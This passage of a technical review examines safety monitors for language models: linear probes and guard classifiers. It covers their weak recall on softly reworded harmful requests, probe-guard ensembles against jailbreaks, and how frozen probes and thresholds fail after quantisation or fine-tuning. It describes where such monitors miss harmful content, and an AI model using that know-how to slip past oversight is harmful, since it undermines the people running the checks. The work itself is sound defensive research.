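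The remaining problem was false alarms on harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. Karne reduced these by adding harmless requests with alarming words in all three versions, and by penalising the guard for changing its original verdicts on harmless text. But recall on persuasively worded harmful requests, which had risen from 8% to 36%, fell to 23%. Retraining still worked better than loosening the original guard's threshold. At 10% false positives, the original guard caught 68% of the answered requests and flagged 11.2% of the harmless ones with alarming words, both worse than the last two guards in the table.

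A common remedy for false alarms made the guards miss more harmful requests. Karne added 1,350 training examples from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Many of these prompts use indirect wording, so the guards learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. Recall on the other benchmarks fell from 55% to 44% for the guard trained on both kinds of request, which was no better than before retraining. For the guard trained on the original wording, recall on answered requests fell to 4%.

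The 89% figure may be too optimistic for other settings, because the same language model and instructions produced the rewrites for training and testing. The rise from 44% to 55% on outside benchmarks is a better guide. Retraining had a similar effect on Llama Guard 3, which went from 5% to 90% on the answered requests, but it increased false alarms more. Karne did not retrain or steer any probe, so it is unclear whether retraining works for probes. All the requests were single messages in English, and the results on answered blunt requests rest on only 12 cases.

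### Why Anthropic's probe and guard worked better together

Cunningham and colleagues' results for Constitutional Classifiers++ seem to suggest the opposite, because a probe and a guard caught more jailbreaks together than either did alone. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They compared the probe with two guards, a small one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third of that size. They averaged the scores of each pair and counted an attack as successful if the model's answer was harmful and the monitor never flagged it.

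The probe and the small guard had the lowest attack success rate of any pair. Averaging the two guards helped only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which favours the pairs slightly, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the small guard. These two also rank attacks less similarly than two guards do, so they infer that the probe uses complementary signals.

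The lower attack success rate is better evidence for this than the rankings are. Suppose a probe ranks five attacks from most to least suspicious as A, B, C, D, E, and a guard ranks them D, C, B, A, E. The rank correlation is zero, but both rank E last, so if each monitor misses only its lowest-ranked attack, both miss E. Measuring shared errors requires counting the attacks that both monitors miss at the thresholds in use.

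| | Karne | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | 647 requests covering many kinds of harm | About 7,000 exchanges concerning weapons |
| Text the monitor scores | The request | The request and the answer |
| Training | Public guards, and probes trained on 3,000 general prompts | Probe and guards trained on synthetic conversations about the tested topics |
| Threshold | 1% of WildChat prompts | 0.1% of WildChat prompts |
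| Adversary | None, only automatic rewording | People trying to jailbreak a model |
| Measure of overlap | Requests that both monitors miss | Correlation between rankings |

Anthropic's monitors did better even though their thresholds were stricter, so the thresholds can't explain the difference. At 0.1% false positives, Karne's monitors missed 298 to 344 of the 344 flipped requests. Anthropic's monitors most likely did better because they also score the model's answer. A softly worded request may reveal little, but a harmful answer has to contain the harmful information unless the attacker gets the model to disguise it. Training on the tested topics probably helped too. The two datasets also hardly overlap, since the model that wrote Karne's rewrites refused to reword 29 requests, most of them about biology.

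Karne's own results give some support to combining a probe with a guard. When Karne averaged the ranks from each pair of monitors, only one pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard, the best single monitor. But averaging sometimes did better than both members of a pair. Qwen3Guard missed 245 flipped requests and the linear probe missed 270, while their average missed 225. The gain was modest, and the two monitors were similarly strong, as in Anthropic's test, where the probe nearly matched the small guard. Averaging the probe with the much stronger gpt-oss-safeguard did worse than gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

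The two studies therefore don't conflict, because a probe and a guard can differ enough to improve each other and both can still be weakest on the requests that the model answers. Cunningham and colleagues did not report recall on refused requests, so their experiment can't show whether their monitors have this weakness.

### Accuracy and timing when monitors see the answer

Guan and colleagues compared probes and guards that score both the prompt and the response. They trained four probes on layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a guard on the same 20,000 examples. They also tested a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard designed to score text as a model writes it. The test data were Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's responses to two well-known kinds of jailbreak.

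The table gives recall and the false-positive rate, first for complete responses and then for monitoring while the model writes. The last column shows how much of the response the model had written at the first alarm, as a median over the harmful responses the monitor caught.

| Monitor | AUROC, complete response | Complete response: recall, false positives | While writing: recall, false positives | First alarm |
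|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1%, 2.1% | 94.8%, 5.8% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned guard | 0.995 | 92.8%, 0.2% | 57.5%, 16.3% | 16% |
| Probe, mean of all tokens | 0.982 | 89.6%, 3.9% | 90.8%, 8.1% | 29% |
| Probe, highest 16-token average | 0.971 | 92.8%, 6.8% | 91.3%, 1.7% | 14% |
| Probe, attention | 0.965 | 85.5%, 3.9% | 82.4%, 4.7% | 15% |
| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 73.7%, 2.5% | 61.8%, 14.5% | 26% |

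On complete responses, the guards were more accurate. The fine-tuned guard and the 16-token probe had the same recall, but the guard flagged about 1 of the 483 safe responses and the probe flagged about 33. The researchers aimed for 1% false positives, but they set the thresholds on only 51 safe responses, so the actual rates varied widely.

While the model was writing, Qwen3Guard caught the most harmful responses and raised the earliest alarms. The 16-token probe caught nearly as many with roughly 750,000 times less computation. It also raised fewer false alarms, about 3 against Qwen3Guard's 10, but there were only 172 safe responses. The fine-tuned guard did badly on unfinished text, perhaps because it was trained only on complete responses. The researchers measured where in the response each alarm came, but not whether harmful content had already appeared, so an early alarm may not have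 stopped it.

The model complied in every harmful case in this test, so these figures are already recall on answered requests. They are far higher than the 4% to 55% that Karne found for monitors that were given only the request. But this test was probably easier. The safe responses came from the same jailbreak prompts, so many were presumably refusals, and a monitor could do well just by distinguishing refusals from compliance. The jailbreaks were also fixed templates that nobody had adapted to the monitors.

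Guan and colleagues report totals for each monitor, which don't show how many misses the monitors share. The fine-tuned guard and the 16-token probe each missed about 25 of the 346 complete harmful responses. If their misses were independent, both would miss about two of the same responses, but with these totals the overlap could be anywhere from zero to about 25. A company deciding whether to run both monitors would need to know the overlap, which it can find by comparing their verdicts on each response.

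## Checking the monitor again after the model is updated

These measurements describe one version of the watched model, but companies often compress their models to save memory, fine-tune them for new tasks or switch to a new release. If the monitor is a probe, its weights and threshold usually stay the same while its input activations change.

### Why a frozen probe depends on one model version

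Suppose an update changes a request's activation at the probe's layer from $h$ to $h'$. The frozen probe's score then changes by

$$s'-s = w\cdot(h'-h).$$

A large movement perpendicular to $w$ therefore changes nothing, while a small movement along $w$ can change many verdicts.

Updating the model can't change a guard's score for a fixed text, but it can change how many harmful answers get past the guard. If fine-tuning makes the model answer requests it used to refuse, some of the requests that the guard misses will now get harmful answers.

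### Testing whether the information is lost or has moved

After an update, the model may still separate harmful from harmless requests but along a different direction, or it may have stopped separating them. The frozen probe fails in both cases. To find out which happened, an engineer trains a new probe on the updated activations, with the same prompts, labels, layer, token position and regularisation, and tests both probes on the same held-out prompts.

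Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (2, 0). The probe has weights (1, 0), which gives an AUROC of 0.92. The table shows three possible updates that leave the harmless average unchanged.

| Harmful average after the update | AUROC, frozen probe | AUROC, new probe | What happened |
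|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.92 | The information moved |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.61 | 0.61 | The update destroyed most of it |
| (1, 1) | 0.76 | 0.84 | Some moved and some disappeared |

The share of the loss that retraining recovers is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{frozen}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{before}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{frozen}}},$$

which is 100%, 0% and about 50% in these cases.

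Real updates can produce the mixed result, in which retraining the probe recovers only part of the lost accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of probes retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so retraining recovered 52% of the loss. According to the paper, these figures don't measure exactly how much information moved and how much disappeared. A retrained probe may miss information that is still present in another form, or regain accuracy by using different features, so neither a low nor a high recovery is conclusive.

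Some updates make the information easier to decode. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that newly trained truth probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3, an open model, than on the base version. After such an update, a frozen probe can keep its old accuracy and still be less accurate than a newly trained one.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The others used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a small addition to it:

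$$W' = W + UV.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the addition has rank 16, as in Duan's experiments, $U$ and $V$ together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Duan trained LoRA additions on general instructions, safety data and privacy data, and tested each as a separate addition and merged into the weights. The twelfth update used QLoRA, which trains the addition on a model already quantised to 4 bits.

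Each of the four monitors was a linear probe on the last token of the prompt. Duan trained five probes per monitor at each of six layers. Three forms of quantisation were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520 cases.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the type | 1.9% | 0% |
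| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is large and appeared in both models. The evidence that QLoRA is worse than LoRA is weaker, because the QLoRA figure comes from safety data alone, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data. The results are also less precise than the number of cases suggests, because each LoRA row comes from only six trained adapters, three per model, and the merged row uses the same six.

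In most cases the information had moved. Duan retrained probes in 42 cases, and the median recovery was 98%.

### Recall at 1% false positives

The damage varied widely between monitors, and AUROC was a poor measure of it at strict thresholds. The medians below cover all updates, including quantisation, which makes up a third of the cases, so the typical loss after fine-tuning is probably larger.

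| Monitor | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 57% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmfulness | 36% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes | 21% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Refusal-compliance | 8% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

AUROC fell only slightly for the high-stakes probes, but their recall fell more than that of the other probes. Individual recall figures are noisy because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts.

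Duan concludes from the refusal-compliance results that retraining a behaviour does not necessarily damage the monitor for it. However, the labels for that monitor mark whether a prompt is safe or unsafe, not whether the model refused it, so the monitor is a second harm probe. The privacy probes may have done worst partly because some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handle personal information.

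### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Duan's recall figures show how well a probe can do with a suitable threshold, but a deployed probe keeps its old one. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A threshold $T$ then flags a share

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

of harmless requests. For 1%, $T$ has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the gap shrinks to 1.33 and the probe flags 9.2%. If the update lowers every score by the same amount, the probe flags 0.04% and misses many more harmful requests. AUROC stays the same in both cases because the order of the scores does.

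*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports 18 comparisons in released models, with thresholds set for 1% false positives. After the update, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

The largest rise in false positives, from 1.0% to 15.1%, came when the researchers moved a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%. Between the first two versions of the chat model, recall fell from 74% to 37%. Most of the rises in false positives occurred between a base model and its chat version, which the researchers ran without its chat template. Deployed chat models normally use the template, so these results may not show how often the problem occurs in practice.

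Shire and Kim tested a simple repair in nine comparisons. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold from the scores, which returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%. The Mistral probe's recall dropped to 35%, slightly below its original level, because its apparent improvement to 79% had come entirely from flagging more prompts, both harmful and harmless.

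### Why some probes survive large changes

Other studies found much smaller drops in AUROC than Duan did. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) moved harm probes from four base models to their chat versions and to versions fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The mean-difference direction for harm turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of prompts and −0.015 to +0.053 on another.

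On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation $d'$ that a new probe achieved. They would have kept 82% to 86% if the rotation alone had weakened them, so part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to their weights and had no effect on their scores. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. However, false alarms increased at the probes' original threshold, from 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models to 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

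The choice of tokens may explain part of the disagreement with Duan. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole message, while Duan used only the last token. Fine-tuning may change the activations at that token more because it comes just before the answer, and they can contain information about whether the model will refuse. When Shire and Kim repeated some tests on the last token, one update lowered AUROC by 0.048. But they also chose new layers for those tests, so the token may not be the only cause.

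*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across versions of the OLMo models. The base models' directions had cosine similarities of 0.72 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained versions, which all had similarities of at least 0.998 with one another. A probe will therefore probably transfer less well from a base model to its first fine-tuned version than between later stages.

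### Realigning activations without labels

When the information has moved, an engineer can translate the new activations into the old coordinates and keep the original probe. Duan's method starts with a set of unlabelled prompts that won't appear in the test. The engineer runs them through both versions of the model and saves pairs of activations, $h_i$ from the old version and $h'_i$ from the new one, at the probe's layer and token position. The next step is to fit a matrix $A$ that predicts the old activations from the new ones. Duan's paper does not specify the fitting method, but regularised regression is a common choice:

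$$\min_A \sum_i \lVert A h'_i-h_i\rVert^2+\rho\lVert A\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\rho$ controls how strongly the fit penalises large entries in $A$. For every new request, the monitor then applies $A$ to the activation before it calculates the score. In the first row of the two-coordinate example, $A$ would swap the coordinates and restore the AUROC of 0.92.

As with a probe carried between different models, the realigned monitor is equivalent to a new linear probe, here with weights $A^\top w$. With the regression above, these are exactly the weights that come from training a probe to reproduce the old probe's scores. Because the old scores serve as labels, the new probe also reproduces the old probe's mistakes. If the old probe depended on lock-picking vocabulary, the new one probably will too.

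Duan tested realignment in 216 cases. In 105, the frozen probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, but the average results were well above this lenient standard. The privacy probes returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harmfulness probes to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the gains came from the correct pairing.

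*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also restored probes in all nine of its cases with a map fitted to unlabelled pairs. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the updates had stretched or mixed the coordinates as well as rotating them.

These results may not carry over to a large production model. Duan used two small models, and the high-stakes prompts came from synthetic templates. The probes used the last prompt token, whereas many deployed monitors also score the answer. In a separate check on 12 cases, probes on the answer lost 0.082 AUROC, while probes on the prompt lost 0.030.

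Realignment may also leave the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim fitted maps on stored harmless prompts and kept the old threshold. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with regularised regression, and in 13 with a map limited to rotations and reflections. An engineer who realigns a probe therefore also has to set a new threshold.

### A routine for rechecking

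*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining safety classifiers after every model update, because simulated changes of 1% to 2% in their inputs made them fail. Real updates often do less damage than that, so it makes sense to measure the classifier's performance on the updated model before retraining it. A high CKA score between the old and new models can't replace this check. CKA between the base versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 was at least 0.99 at every layer, yet Shire and Kim found that false positives tripled.

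The engineer should keep several thousand harmless prompts, labelled harmful prompts, the matched rewordings, and the old model's activations on a set of unlabelled prompts. Which tests to repeat depends on the update.

| Update | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | False positives and recall at the old threshold, and a few of the most important feature ablations |
| Fine-tuning | The same tests, plus the comparison with a new probe, recall on answered and refused requests, matched rewordings, and ablations in both the monitor and the model |
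| New base model | All of the tests, starting with a new layer sweep |

The feature ablations are worth repeating even after quantisation. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), also by Duan, warns that a quantised model can predict text about as well as before even though its sparse autoencoder features have changed. After switching to an unrelated base model, the engineer can use a probe carried over with anchor texts until they have trained a new one. For a guard, the engineer needs to run only the tests on answered requests and on the new model's answers.

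If the probe still fits the model, the engineer first counts false positives at the old threshold, then sets a new threshold that gives 1% false positives and measures recall on the harmful prompts. With 500 harmful prompts, a recall of 70% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a drop of one or two points is not a reason to retrain.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| False positives have doubled or halved, but recall at the new threshold is unchanged | Keep the probe and use the new threshold |
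| Recall at the new threshold has clearly fallen, and a newly trained probe restores it | Realign the old probe or deploy the new one |
| A new probe at the same layer does no better | Repeat the layer sweep and retrain at the best layer and token position |
| New probes do badly at every layer | Use a guard |

Retraining is usually better in the second row if the engineer still has the original training data. Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model, so the old labels remain valid and the engineer only has to rerun the prompts. Realignment is more useful when the data is gone or the labels describe the old model's answers. It also saves work when several probes share a layer, because one map can repair them all. After either repair, the engineer has to repeat the ablations and feature comparisons.
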